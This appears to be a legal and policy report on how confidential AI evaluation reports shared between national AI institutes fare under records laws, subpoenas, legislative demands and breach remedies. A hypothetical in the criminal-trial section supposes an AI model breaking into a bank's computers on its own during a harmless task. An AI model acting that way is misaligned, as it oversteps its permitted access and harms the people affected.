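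A supervisor could rely on the reference to supervision to withhold foreign files, arguing that releasing them would make its counterparts less willing to cooperate. The five-year rule concerns only information whose secrecy depends on its commercial importance. Because the duty of secrecy comes from EU legislation, the supervisor could make this argument whether the file arrived under a memorandum or a treaty. B's institute could not use these rulings, because the directives cover only financial supervisors.

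### The case for public access

Secrecy between authorities can hide how a government treats its own citizens. Congress required the IRS to note when outsiders contacted it about a taxpayer's request for a ruling, so that the public could detect improper influence. In memoranda written between 1979 and 1983, quoted by Tax Analysts, the IRS maintained that treaty secrecy overrode this requirement when the outsider was a foreign tax authority, which meant the public would not even learn that the contact had occurred.

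The protective statutes can also let foreign law determine what the public may read. Under section 24(d), the SEC can refuse to release a document if doing so would violate another country's law, even if the document is important to American investors. In Canada, if a company tells an authority about a dangerous fault in its product, the authority may in some cases publish the information for public safety reasons, unless it is a trade secret. But if a foreign regulator supplies the same information in confidence, the authority can publish it only if that regulator's government consents or has already published it.

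The main argument for withholding these records is that a foreign authority might otherwise send nothing. The public still would not see the document, and the domestic regulator would lose a warning that might help it protect people. This argument is persuasive for a company's technical details and for evidence in a current investigation, but less so for legal reasoning that officials apply to the public. The Joint Committee on Taxation staff made a similar distinction. Their study recommended protecting treaty information but urged the IRS to publish its final written legal interpretations, because people are entitled to know the rules that officials apply to them.

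Congress has sometimes decided that an exemption it granted was too broad. In July 2010 it gave the SEC a broad exemption for records obtained through its examinations of financial firms. Eleven weeks later, according to the legislative notes in the U.S. Code, it replaced this with a provision that placed the SEC and the firms it examines under the existing exemption for reports on financial institutions. Congress left the protection for foreign records in place.

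Time limits can reduce the conflict between public access and cooperation. Under the 36-month default in section 708(b), the FDA and its partners must decide whether they need longer, and under *Baumeister*, companies must justify keeping older information secret. A's and B's institutes could likewise agree that B may release the description of a weakness on a fixed date, or once the developer has repaired it. In Britain, such a limit could have legal effect even in a non-binding memorandum, because the information would cease to be confidential under section 27 once the memorandum's terms no longer required secrecy and A could no longer reasonably expect it.

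## Court orders, criminal trials and legislative demands

An exemption from a records law lets an agency refuse a request from the public, but it does not usually excuse the agency from obeying a court. A journalist who requests A's report under the Freedom of Information Act need not give a reason, and an agency that releases the report to one requester can hardly refuse the next. A litigant, by contrast, has to show that the report is relevant to a lawsuit. The judge may read it privately, remove some passages, or issue a protective order that lets only the litigant's lawyers and experts read it and forbids them to use it outside the case. With these safeguards, a judge may give a litigant a document that the agency could lawfully withhold from a journalist.

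### A subpoena to an American agency

Suppose B is the United States and its institute is CAISI, the AI institute in the Commerce Department. The litigant claims that the developer's model caused harm and subpoenas the institute, which is not a party to the lawsuit.

Under the Commerce Department's rules in the eCFR's *Testimony by Employees and the Production of Documents in Legal Proceedings*, staff must forward the subpoena to the department's lawyers, who decide whether to comply. The litigant must apply at least 30 days ahead, explain why the document is relevant and show that it is not reasonably available elsewhere. Without authorised consent, the department will not release a document if doing so would improperly reveal trade secrets or information protected by law or by a non-disclosure agreement. If a judge orders an employee to comply anyway, the employee must "respectfully decline".

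In *United States ex rel. Touhy v. Ragen* (1951), the Supreme Court held that courts cannot punish officials for contempt when they refuse a subpoena under valid agency rules. Nearly every federal agency now has such rules, according to *Closing the Touhy Gap*, a study in the Columbia Law Review. Litigants can still challenge a refusal, but federal appeals courts disagree about the test. The largest group requires the litigant to prove that the refusal was arbitrary and capricious. A smaller group treats the agency like any other witness, so it must hand over the document unless it can show that the document is privileged or compliance would be too burdensome. The study estimates that a litigant's chance of success is about 26 percentage points higher under the second approach.

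That approach began with a lawsuit over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Exxon subpoenaed ten federal employees, and their agencies told eight of them not to testify. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1994), the court held that the statute behind the agencies' rules does not by itself authorise agency heads to withhold evidence from a valid federal subpoena. In *Carter et al v. High Country Mercantile, Inc. et al* (2009), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri likewise concluded that neither the statute nor the rules create a privilege. In some courts, therefore, the rules determine little more than who first decides whether to release evidence.

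The Commerce rules give some weight to contracts. If the developer supplied its technical details under a non-disclosure agreement, the department could cite that agreement when refusing to disclose them. A non-binding memorandum with A's institute would be a weaker basis for refusal.

### Privileges and comity

In a court that treats agencies like other witnesses, B's institute would probably need a privilege, a legal right to withhold evidence. It might use the law enforcement privilege, under which a court weighs the public interest in secrecy against the litigant's need. Miller, Nordlander and Owens (2010), in *U.S. Discovery of European Union and U.S. Leniency Applications*, describe how the Justice Department used this privilege after Micron, a memory chip maker, confessed to a cartel in the hope of leniency. Shareholders suing Micron wanted the department's notes of interviews with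 Micron's staff. The court refused in 2010 because disclosure would have damaged the leniency programme and ongoing investigations.

An AI institute that does not investigate crimes would struggle to claim this privilege. It could try the deliberative process privilege, which protects advice and opinions that officials exchange before a decision, but generally not facts such as test results. American law has no absolute privilege for trade secrets, and judges usually protect them by restricting who may read them.

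The institute could also argue that disclosure would harm relations with country A. American courts consider such arguments under the doctrine of comity, or respect for the laws and interests of other countries. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1987 decision in *Société Nat. Ind. Aéro. v. U. S. Dist. Court*, usually called *Aérospatiale*. The plaintiffs were suing two French state-owned aircraft makers and wanted documents held in France. The companies argued that the plaintiffs should first use the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty on obtaining evidence abroad, and that a French statute forbade the companies to hand the documents over directly.

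The Court held that the treaty's procedures were optional. It also held that a foreign secrecy law does not stop an American court from ordering a party to produce evidence, even if producing it would violate that law. The judge should treat such a law only as evidence of what the foreign government wants to protect, and should weigh five factors:

- how important the document is to the lawsuit
- how specific the request is
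- whether the information originated in the United States
- whether the litigant could obtain it in another way
- how far refusal would harm important American interests, or disclosure would harm those of the country where the information is located.

It is unclear how much these factors would help B's institute. *Aérospatiale* concerned documents that foreign companies held abroad, whereas A's report would be in an American agency's files. Read literally, the last factor concerns the country where the information is located, which would be the United States. But lower courts have applied the factors to European regulators' documents that companies could obtain in the United States, so a judge would probably at least consider an objection from A's government.

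### When the litigant turns to the developer

The litigant may be able to get A's report from the developer instead of the institute. The developer is the defendant and may have its own copy, and the Commerce Department's rules do not protect documents that a company holds. Plaintiffs in American antitrust cases have often sought papers from the European Commission's investigations from defendants in this way, as Miller and colleagues and Cleary Gottlieb's *US Court Rules That Confidential European Commission Documents Are Not Discoverable* (2010) describe.

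| Case | What the plaintiffs wanted from the companies | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Vitamins* (2002) | Statements the companies had made to the Commission in return for leniency | The court ordered disclosure |
| *Methionine* (2002) | Leniency papers, of which the plaintiffs already had a redacted copy | The court refused |
| *Rubber Chemicals* (2007) | A company's communications with the Commission | The court refused, partly because the company had already handed over its business records |
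| *Flat Glass* (2009) | The Commission's formal objections and other material from its file | The court ordered disclosure, and the Commission asked it to reconsider |
| *Payment Card* (2010) | The Commission's objections to Visa and a recording of a MasterCard hearing | The court refused, overturning a magistrate judge's order |

Miller's firm represented the Commission in *Flat Glass*, and Cleary Gottlieb represented it in *Payment Card*, so both had reason to emphasise the rulings in favour of secrecy. But their accounts also include the Commission's defeats, and American courts had no settled rule.

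The Commission objected in all five cases. The *Methionine* court gave its letter considerable weight because the judge did not have to guess a foreign government's views. The Commission also sent letters in *Vitamins* and *Flat Glass* but lost both times. In *Vitamins* it raised the law enforcement privilege only after the first ruling, and the court answered that a government cannot use this privilege to protect documents held by someone else.

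The courts that refused disclosure thought the plaintiffs could manage without the documents. In *Rubber Chemicals*, the company had already produced what it gave the Justice Department, and the Commission had published a decision summarising the case. A litigant harmed by an AI model might have no substitute for A's report, especially if nobody else had tested the model before its release. The first and fourth comity factors would then favour disclosure.

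Even a successful objection protects only part of the evidence. The *Payment Card* judge protected the documents the Commission had written but noted that the plaintiffs could still obtain the companies' existing business records, including any the companies had given the Commission. The developer's test results and internal messages would likewise remain available to the litigant. A's institute could reduce the risk to its report by letting the developer read it without keeping a copy, since the developer would then have no copy to hand over.

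### Two rulings from the EU Court of Justice

European financial supervisors have a duty of professional secrecy, which gives them a firmer starting point for resisting disclosure than an American agency arguing from comity. On 13 September 2018, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided two cases in which people sought a supervisor's files for use in legal proceedings. Its *National financial supervisory authorities may have an obligation to disclose information* (2018) summarises both.

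In *UBS Europe*, Luxembourg's financial supervisor had found a company director, DV, untrustworthy and required him to resign. Its reasons included his role in setting up Luxalpha, an investment company allegedly involved in Bernard Madoff's fraud. To defend himself, DV asked for documents that the supervisor had collected while investigating Luxalpha and its depositary bank, UBS. The supervisor refused, citing professional secrecy.

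EU law allowed an exception to secrecy in "cases covered by criminal law". The Court held that this exception covered proceedings and penalties under national criminal law, which did not include an order to resign. But it held that supervisors must reconcile secrecy with the rights of the defence in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The national court must first check whether the documents are objectively connected to the complaints upheld against the person. If they are, it must weigh that person's need for them against the reasons for secrecy, separately for each piece of information.

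Enzo Buccioni held an account at an Italian bank that went into compulsory liquidation in 2012, and the deposit protection fund repaid only part of his money. He asked the Bank of Italy for documents about its supervision of the bank, so that he could decide whether to bring a civil claim against either institution. The Bank of Italy withheld some of the documents.

The Court accepted that a supervisor may disclose confidential information for use in civil or commercial proceedings when a bank has failed, but only to people whom the failure directly concerns. The information must not concern third parties involved in attempts to rescue the bank. The applicant need not have started a lawsuit, but must identify what it would be about and offer "precise and consistent evidence" plausibly suggesting that the information is relevant. The authority or court then weighs the applicant's interest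 against the interest in secrecy, again for each piece of information.

In *Towards a Single Standard*, Smits and Badenhoop (2019) treat these rulings and *Baumeister* as parts of one approach to secrecy in financial supervision. A supervisor may therefore withhold a file from a curious investor but have to disclose part of it to someone who needs it to contest a penalty or pursue a specific claim. Both cases concerned a supervisor's files on firms in its own country, so the Court did not have to decide how much weight to give a foreign sender's objection.

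The financial directives do not cover an AI institute, but the Court's reasoning about defence rights could apply beyond them. The Court applied the Charter because the Luxembourg supervisor was acting under national rules that implemented EU law, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-358/16 / Judgment* (2018). If an authority in an EU country used A's report to penalise a developer under EU law, the developer could make an argument like DV's.

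### Why a criminal defendant's claim is stronger

Suppose prosecutors in country B charge a programmer with using the developer's model to break into a bank's computers. The programmer says the model did this on its own while carrying out a harmless task. A's report describes the same behaviour in tests, so it could help the defence.

In the United States, *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the defendant and is material to guilt or punishment. This duty extends to evidence held by others acting for the government in the case, so it could cover the report if B's institute had helped the investigation. Otherwise, the programmer would probably have to subpoena the report. The Commerce Department's rules on subpoenas apply in criminal courts too, but they require the department's lawyers to consider whether refusal would deny someone's constitutional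 rights. *How To Subpoena A Government Agent* (O'Connell, 2011) prepares defence lawyers for similar rules at the FBI and other agencies.

A's and B's institutes cannot waive the programmer's right because it is not theirs. In the United States, the right comes from the Constitution, which prevails over statutes and treaties. Governments that share evidence have made allowance for such rights, for example through the exception for defendants in the American antitrust act of 1994.

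A judge can often limit the harm from disclosure by approving a redacted copy or a summary, or restricting what the defence lawyers may do with the document. If a fair trial requires the full document and the government will not release it, the prosecutors may have to drop the charge. B's institute could therefore promise to ask prosecutors not to rely on A's report, but it could not guarantee that defendants would never see it.

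### The committee's demand

A legislative committee can demand a document without a lawsuit or a judge's permission. The US Congress can subpoena records on any subject it might legislate on, and a witness who defies a subpoena risks prosecution for contempt. The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act do not apply to Congress. The Commerce Department's rules on subpoenas do not cover congressional subpoenas either, so CAISI could not cite those rules to refuse a committee's demand.

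The main restraints are political. The President can claim executive privilege, and agencies often negotiate, for example by offering a redacted copy or letting members read the document in private. If the committee obtains a copy, it may decide to publish it, and the Constitution protects its members from lawsuits over their legislative acts.

Committees can also seek regulators' documents from companies. The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026) says the committee subpoenaed ten technology companies for their communications with foreign governments about content moderation. In January 2026 the committee published a document it had obtained by subpoena, the European Commission's 183-page decision to fine the social media company X €120 million. The Commission had not yet released the decision, and its spokesperson told Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in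 *EU Decision Behind €120m Fine on Musk's X Released by US Lawmakers*, that it publishes decisions only after checking them for sensitive or confidential information.

No memorandum between regulators could have prevented this, because the Commission had sent the decision to the company it was fining. The threat of publication may also change how officials work. In a March 2026 letter to TikTok, the House Judiciary Committee (2026) cites reporting that EU officials had begun using an encrypted app instead of email, often with messages set to delete automatically. If the reporting is correct, officials are leaving fewer records for EU courts and citizens as well as for Congress.

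In the hypothetical case, the memorandum would not restrain the committee. A statute could, but only if the legislature had limited its own access, and the American protective statutes preserve that access. A treaty might give country A grounds for complaint against country B if the committee published the report, but it would not by itself entitle B's institute to refuse the committee. The institute's best protection would be to agree with the committee on how members may read the report before handing over a copy.

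### A challenge in the sender's courts

Courts can also hear objections from people whose information an authority sends abroad. In *AA and EA v. Securities and Futures Commission*, a Hong Kong investment firm and its majority owner challenged the transfer of their information to Japanese regulators. The firm had traded shares in a Japanese company in September 2013, shortly before the company joined the Nikkei stock index. Hong Kong's securities regulator, the SFC, suspected market manipulation.

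In May 2014 the SFC used its statutory powers to demand details of the trades. The firm and its lawyers supplied the data without claiming the privilege against self-incrimination, the right not to give evidence against oneself. The SFC then told the Japanese authorities about the case, and they requested its help under the IOSCO memorandum, according to Clifford Chance's *Hong Kong court clarifies individuals' right against self-incrimination under section 181* (2019). The SFC let Japanese officials attend its interview with the owner, whose lawyers were also present (Mayer Brown, 2019). It also gave the Japanese authorities the material it had collected, which they used in proceedings in Japan.

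The court dismissed the challenge (Securities and Futures Commission, *Court dismisses judicial review application against SFC*, 2019). It also confirmed that the power to demand trading information does not remove the privilege against self-incrimination. Someone who claims the privilege has a "reasonable excuse" for not answering (Conventus Law, 2019). For people in the firm's position, the time to claim the privilege is when the regulator first asks, before it can send any answers abroad.

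The IOSCO memorandum gave the Japanese authorities a procedure for requesting information, but the SFC's power to demand it came from Hong Kong legislation. Yiu's *Hong Kong court upholds SFC action* describes another case, in which a man from mainland China unsuccessfully challenged a search of his home that the SFC had carried out to help the mainland's regulator. A's institute has no comparable powers. To stop A from sending its report, a developer would more likely rely on the terms under which it had supplied its technical details than on a right to silence.

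### What each instrument adds before a judge

A memorandum gives a judge evidence that A sent the report in confidence and expected B to keep it secret. A notice clause like IOSCO's also gives A's government time to write to the court before the judge decides. The *Methionine* ruling suggests that such a letter can help, especially if it explains what harm disclosure would cause. The judge can still find that the litigant's need for the report outweighs the need to keep it confidential.

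A protective statute can prevent that weighing. In a lawsuit between private parties, the SEC can withhold qualifying foreign records no matter how useful they would be to the plaintiff, but a federal court order overrides the FDA's protection. A statutory gateway alone would not give B's institute grounds to refuse a subpoena.

A treaty clause strengthens an argument from comity, since disclosure might put the recipient's country in breach of international law, but the clause has to be explicit. In *Aérospatiale* the Supreme Court refused to treat the Hague Convention as a limit on American courts' ordinary powers because the text did not plainly impose one. A clause that only provides for confidentiality could fail for the same reason, and even an explicit one might need an act of Congress before a judge would enforce it.

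If it has only a memorandum to rely on, B's institute could ask the judge to refuse the subpoena out of respect for country A, but it should also propose a protective order in case that argument fails. Under such an order, the litigant's experts could read the report at the institute's offices, and the court could keep any quoted passages out of the public file.

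## Breaches and their remedies

After B's employee gives A's report to the press, A's institute will want to know what else has leaked and whether its next report would be safe. The developer will want compensation, and a prosecutor may want to punish the employee. Memoranda, statutes and treaties differ greatly in how much they help each of them.

### What a sender can do under a memorandum

If an employee of institute B leaks a report that institute A sent under a memorandum, the memorandum lets A ask how the leak happened, which other files the employee could open and what B has done to secure them. A can stop sending reports the same day, because it had no duty to send them, and it can withdraw from the memorandum altogether. It cannot force B to investigate or answer its questions. B may also lose the trust of any other institutes in the arrangement, but only if A tells them about the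 leak.

Stopping the exchange can bring a quick response. In May 2017 American officials leaked details of the British investigation into the Manchester Arena bombing, and The New York Times published photographs of evidence from the scene. Greater Manchester Police stopped sharing information about the attack with the United States, then resumed within about a day, after receiving fresh assurances. The police needed no court or treaty to do this. But the photographs stayed in circulation, and the police had a strong interest in resuming the exchange because it helped them too.

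Few comparable cases between regulators are public, but this is weak evidence that regulators keep each other's secrets well. A sender that announces a leak alarms the companies whose secrets it has sent abroad, and a recipient has obvious reasons to keep quiet, so some incidents may go unreported. Noseda (2025), a London lawyer who has long criticised automatic exchanges of tax data, told the OECD in a letter, *Security concerns relating to CRS data transmission*, that at least one country had confirmed an interruption of transfers to a partner over a "possible security incident". The letter does not name the partner, so it is at most a starting point for further inquiry.

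### The breach at Bulgaria's tax agency

The best-documented case concerns tax data exchanged under binding rules, the OECD's Common Reporting Standard. Tax authorities automatically send each other details of bank accounts held by each other's residents. In July 2019 hackers broke into Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency, and someone gave the media a large amount of its data. This was an attack from outside, unlike the leak by B's employee, but Bulgaria's partners faced the same problem as A's institute, because information they had sent in confidence had leaked and they were due to send more.

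The agency found that hackers had reached 3% of its databases, according to Tax Notes. The stolen files covered about 4 million living and 1.1 million dead Bulgarians, and included tax returns and value-added tax refund requests. They also contained data that other countries had sent under the reporting standard and EU directives, and material from Eurofisc, the EU's network against tax fraud. Canada and Belgium confirmed that the breach affected some of their residents. An official of the Global Forum, the OECD-based body that monitors these exchanges, called it the first breach of data exchanged under the standard.

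The Global Forum suspended exchanges as soon as it learned of the data breach at Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency, and assembled a team of data security experts to examine the agency's systems. According to the OECD's *Statement on the data breach in the National Revenue Agency of Bulgaria* (2019), other countries would not be obliged to send Bulgaria data automatically until the experts had completed a satisfactory review and Bulgaria had corrected the deficiencies they found.

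Belgium halted all automatic exchange with Bulgaria, and Germany suspended exchange of income tax and value-added tax data until Bulgaria restored its safeguards. Singapore suspended part of its exchange, according to BNR's *National Revenue Agency did not take enough measures*.

Switzerland took longer because its law required the Federal Council, the country's government, to approve a suspension. The Council approved it on 20 September, about two months after the breach and shortly before the next transfer was due. According to the State Secretariat for International Finance's *Switzerland suspends AEOI with Bulgaria* (2019), exchange would resume only once the Global Forum had validated Bulgaria's corrective measures. Nine months after the Council's decision, the Swiss parliament shortened the procedure by amending the Swiss Confederation's *Federal Act on the International Automatic Exchange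 of Information in Tax Matters* (2015). Under the amendment, the responsible authority suspends exchange on its own for as long as a partner fails to meet the OECD's requirements on confidentiality and data security.

The suspension stopped data going to Bulgaria but not data coming from it. In October 2019 the Swiss Federal Tax Administration's *Exchange of information with 75 countries on around 3.1 million financial accounts* (2019) listed Bulgaria among the countries that had sent Switzerland data but received none. Bulgaria lost information it could have used to collect tax. This was a better penalty than halting the exchange completely, which would also have punished the countries whose data had leaked.

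Something similar happened with the reports in which large multinational companies set out their income and taxes country by country. Bulgaria declared itself "non-reciprocal" for these reports in August 2019, meaning it would send them but not receive them, according to the OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting* (2020). The OECD's review does not give the reason, but the timing suggests it was the breach. Diacron's *Interim measures for non-reciprocal status for automatic exchange of CbC reports* (2020) says the agency planned to ask its partners for the reports under bilateral agreements until automatic exchange resumed. A recipient that loses automatic access may therefore still obtain some information case by case, if its partners agree.

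Exchange had apparently resumed by 2022, when the OECD reported in a peer review that Bulgaria's partners had raised no concerns about how it received information. Bulgaria first had to satisfy outside experts, a stronger check than the Manchester police's assurances provided. But the Global Forum also requires countries to pass a security assessment before they receive any data, and that requirement had not prevented the breach.

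The European Union later wrote this kind of response into law in a 2021 directive on tax cooperation. The directive's procedure for data breaches may include suspending exchange with the country concerned until it has fixed the problem. Its definition of a breach covers deliberate unlawful acts, negligence and accidents, so it would include an employee's leak as well as a hack.

### What a treaty adds for the sender

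If B promised confidentiality in a treaty, A's government can claim that B has broken international law. It must first show that the leak counts as an act of the state. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for what its officials do in an official capacity, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. B could argue that an employee who calls a journalist acts privately. A would reply that the employee had the report only because of their official job.

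A can avoid much of that dispute by relying on a different breach. If the treaty requires B to protect the report, B may have breached that duty by giving too many people access or ignoring warnings about the employee. Similarly, the hackers in the Bulgarian case were not acting for the state, but a country can still breach a duty to safeguard information by leaving its systems open to attack.

A state that breaks an obligation owes full reparation, which can mean restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation or formally acknowledging the wrong. Secrecy can't be restored once newspapers have printed the report. Compensation covers financial loss, but A's institute may have lost little money. Most of the loss falls on the developer, and A's government can decide whether to claim for that loss. Under the traditional rules of diplomatic protection, a government takes up claims only for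 its own nationals, usually after they have tried the other country's courts. Those rules also don't require it to give them the money it recovers.

These rules work badly for AI developers, because many come from countries outside the treaty. Suppose a British institute tests an American model and sends its report to Japan under a treaty between the two countries, and the report leaks there. Britain could complain that Japan had broken the treaty, but the developer is not British, and the United States, which could speak for the developer, would not be a party to the treaty.

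Even a strong claim may never reach a judge, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and cooperation agreements commonly leave disputes to consultation. A's government would then have to rely on diplomacy, though it could still describe the leak as a violation of law.

The Vienna Convention also allows a party to suspend or end a bilateral treaty after a "material breach", which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Confidentiality is surely essential to an agreement to exchange secrets, but the parties could dispute whether one leak by one employee is serious enough. The procedure is slow because a party must normally notify the other and allow at least three months for objections, except in cases of special urgency.

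Drafters can avoid this delay by including a suspension clause. The competent authority agreement for the Common Reporting Standard lets an authority suspend exchange immediately by written notice after significant non-compliance by a partner, such as a breach of the confidentiality rules. Without such a clause, A's institute could be worse off after a leak under a binding duty to send information than under a memorandum, because A would need a legal reason to withhold its next report.

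### A commission for confidentiality disputes

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further than most treaties by creating a body for disputes about leaked secrets. Under its Confidentiality Annex, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, must investigate when there is sufficient indication of a breach. The head can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. But the organisation itself is not liable under the annex for breaches its staff commit, so a chemical company cannot seek compensation from the most obvious source.

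When a breach involves both a member state and the organisation, the case goes to the Commission for the Settlement of Disputes Related to Confidentiality under the annex. Its 20 members include diplomats, technical specialists and international lawyers, who act in a personal capacity. According to OPCW (2016), the commission may also handle confidentiality disputes that two member states cannot settle between themselves. A company cannot start a case and has to persuade a government to do so.

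The commission seems never to have decided a real dispute. At its eighteenth meeting, in 2016, members practised handling a case. *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (Melono, 2024) records that it was still meeting annually eight years later, and OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* lists a November 2022 revision of its operating procedures. The apparent lack of cases could mean that the organisation's classification system works, that states settle problems quietly, or that governments do not think a dispute over a company's secrets is worth the trouble. The commission has a procedure that states have agreed and rehearsed, but there is no record of what a victim obtains from it.

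### Prosecuting the person responsible

A statutory gateway usually comes with criminal penalties. Under section 352 of Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, anyone who discloses confidential information in breach of section 348 commits an offence and faces up to two years in prison. It is also an offence to use information received through the gateway in a way the disclosure regulations forbid. Defendants have a defence if they prove they neither knew nor had reason to suspect that the information was protected, and that they took all reasonable precautions.

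A foreign official who leaks a British file would be hard to prosecute in Britain, even though section 348 also binds people outside the regulator who obtain its information, and so could seem to cover the official. British courts presume that an offence covers only conduct in the United Kingdom unless Parliament has indicated otherwise. Even if a court accepted the case, British police could not arrest the official abroad. Extradition generally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and some countries refuse to extradite their own nationals. A foreign government might also resist handing over its own employee for something done at work.

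B's law therefore matters most to A's institute. Prosecutors could consider the Trade Secrets Act if B were the United States, or section 3 of the Official Secrets Act 1989 if it were Britain. Section 3 makes it an offence for a civil servant or government contractor to make a damaging disclosure of confidential information obtained from another state. The offence does not depend on a memorandum or treaty, and it covers institutes that have no statute of their own. The prosecutor must prove damage, but the information's confidentiality may be enough to establish it.

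Country A's institute can only ask for a prosecution. The prosecutor in country B may be unable to identify the journalist's source, or may conclude that the public needed to know about a dangerous model. A trial could also draw more attention to the report. In Bulgaria, police arrested two employees of a cybersecurity company within weeks, and prosecutors charged them. But a government can more easily prosecute outsiders who break into its computers than one of its own officials who has exposed something embarrassing.

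Punishment does not compensate the developer either, because a fine on a public agency is paid to another public body. Bulgaria's data protection commission, for example, fined the tax agency about €2.5 million for failing to protect personal data, and the agency appealed.

### What the company can recover

A memorandum gives the developer no rights, and a treaty usually doesn't either, so the developer has to look for a claim in domestic law. The outcome depends heavily on whom it sues and where.

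Suing B's institute in the developer's own country would probably fail because of state immunity, the rule that one state's courts generally do not judge another state. The US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act makes only narrow exceptions, for commercial activity and for some wrongs that cause loss in the United States. In 2020 a federal appeals court held Qatar immune from a lawsuit by an American businessman who accused it of hacking his computers and passing his emails to journalists. Britain's State Immunity Act 1978 has an exception for personal injury and damage to tangible property, which would not cover the loss of a secret.

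B's institute could lose its immunity if it had signed its own non-disclosure agreement with the developer. The developer could then argue that the agreement was a commercial transaction, for which neither American nor British law grants immunity. The institute could also waive its immunity in writing. A memorandum between the two institutes would not give the developer that argument or waive the immunity.

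State immunity does not protect a government in its own courts, so the developer could sue in country B. But the law there may not hold an employer responsible for an employee who leaks information for personal reasons. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an employee who had published thousands of colleagues' payroll details because of a grudge. In a British court, the developer would have a stronger case if it could show that the institute itself had been careless with the report.

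In the United States, a company can sometimes claim compensation from the government for taking its property. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto spent more than $23.6 million developing health, safety and environmental data that it gave to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. Congress then let the agency publish much of this data and use it when considering competitors' applications. The Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, but held that Monsanto's rights depended on when it submitted each item.

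The law expressly guaranteed confidentiality for data submitted between October 1972 and September 1978, so Monsanto could reasonably expect secrecy for that data, and disclosing it could be a taking. Data submitted before or after that period had no such guarantee, and the Court held that the Trade Secrets Act did not provide one, because it does not promise submitters confidentiality. Monsanto also could not stop publication in advance, because it could seek compensation afterwards.

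The ruling gives an AI developer limited help. A developer that hands over technical details without an express promise of secrecy may have no property claim if the government publishes them. A takings claim also generally requires an act that the government authorised, which rules out a leak by a rogue employee. The developer could use the ruling more easily against an American institute that deliberately sent the developer's secrets abroad in breach of an express promise.

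The Federal Tort Claims Act may be more useful for mistakes and misconduct. The FDA once posted on its website confidential details of how Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals made a thyroid drug, and left them there for months. In 2005 the federal appeals court in Washington allowed the company to sue for damages, because the agency had no discretion to publish trade secrets. But the act covers only employees acting within the scope of their jobs, so the government could again argue that a deliberate leaker was acting on their own account.

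EU institutions must compensate people for damage directly caused by a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect them. In *Adams v. Commission* (1985), an employee of the Swiss drug maker Hoffmann-La Roche had given the European Commission documents about the company's anticompetitive conduct. The Commission released papers that helped the company identify the employee, whom the Swiss authorities arrested. The Court of Justice held the Commission liable, partly because it had not warned the informant of the danger, but halved the compensation because the informant had also been careless.

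Proving the amount of a loss can be as hard as proving fault. In *Idromacchine* (2011), the EU's General Court found that the Commission had breached professional secrecy by publishing damaging statements about an Italian manufacturer. The court awarded the company €20,000 for harm to its reputation and rejected the rest of its claim. An AI developer whose information leaked would likewise have to show that it lost customers or an advantage because of the leak, rather than because a rival independently discovered the same technique.

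Individuals whose data leaked from the Bulgarian agency are better placed to claim compensation than a company would be, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects people and not companies' trade secrets. Several hundred sued, and in December 2023 the Court of Justice held that, under the regulation, a well-founded fear that someone will misuse stolen personal data can itself count as damage. It also held that the agency had to prove its security measures were appropriate.

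### Do binding instruments give better remedies?

A treaty claim is most useful when B's state openly plans a disclosure, because A can object on legal grounds while the report is still secret. A leak comes without warning, and once it has happened, a treaty's binding promise may add little to what a memorandum offers.

The Bulgarian case supports this view. The countries concerned had binding obligations, yet as far as is publicly known, they responded by withholding further data until Bulgaria repaired its systems. Regulators with a memorandum could also withhold data, and Switzerland's experience shows that a formal legal framework can delay that step. The tax system's advantage was its common security standards and a team of experts who could judge whether Bulgaria had met them. Governments could add both to a non-binding arrangement, although a binding one may make it easier to pay for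 them and to insist on an inspection.

Domestic statutes do more to prevent leaks than treaties do, because B's prosecutors can enforce them directly against B's employee, but they work mainly by deterring staff. The developer may benefit more from an enforceable contract with the institute that holds its secrets than from a memorandum or treaty between governments.

How much a remedy can achieve also depends on what leaked. If a leaked report describes a way to bypass a model's safeguards, the developer may be able to fix the weakness before many people exploit it, if someone warns the developer quickly. The Bulgarian agency worked with foreign tax authorities to notify the people affected, and *Adams* shows that failing to pass on a warning can itself make an authority liable. If the report reveals a training method, a warning helps much less, because competitors can keep using what they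 have read.

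## What AI institutes can promise today

Most real AI institutes resemble the two in the hypothetical case, because ministers or officials set them up and no legislature gave them powers of their own. The main exception is the EU AI Office, which enforces part of the EU's AI Act. The table gives the position of four such bodies in December 2026.

| Institute | What created it | Can it compel access to a model? | Main grounds for refusing a records request |
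|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (United States) | A Commerce Department decision in 2023 | No | Exemptions for commercial and classified information |
| UK AI Security Institute | A government decision in 2023 | No | Several exemptions, most with a public interest test |
| Canada's AI safety institute | A government decision in 2024 | No | A mandatory exemption for foreign governments' confidences, and another for companies' secrets |
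| EU AI Office | A Commission decision in 2024, with powers from the AI Act | Yes, for general-purpose models on the EU market | Exceptions for international relations and commercial interests |

These bodies also belong to an international network, formed in November 2024, which gives no member a legal right to another's findings. South Korea, another member, has an AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, that provides for a safety research institute but leaves the supervision of developers to the science ministry.

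### The American institute and its testing agreements

The Commerce Department placed its AI institute, CAISSI, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The acronym now stands for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Burke (2026), in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, puts the institute's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The institute still has no statutory basis, though a House committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

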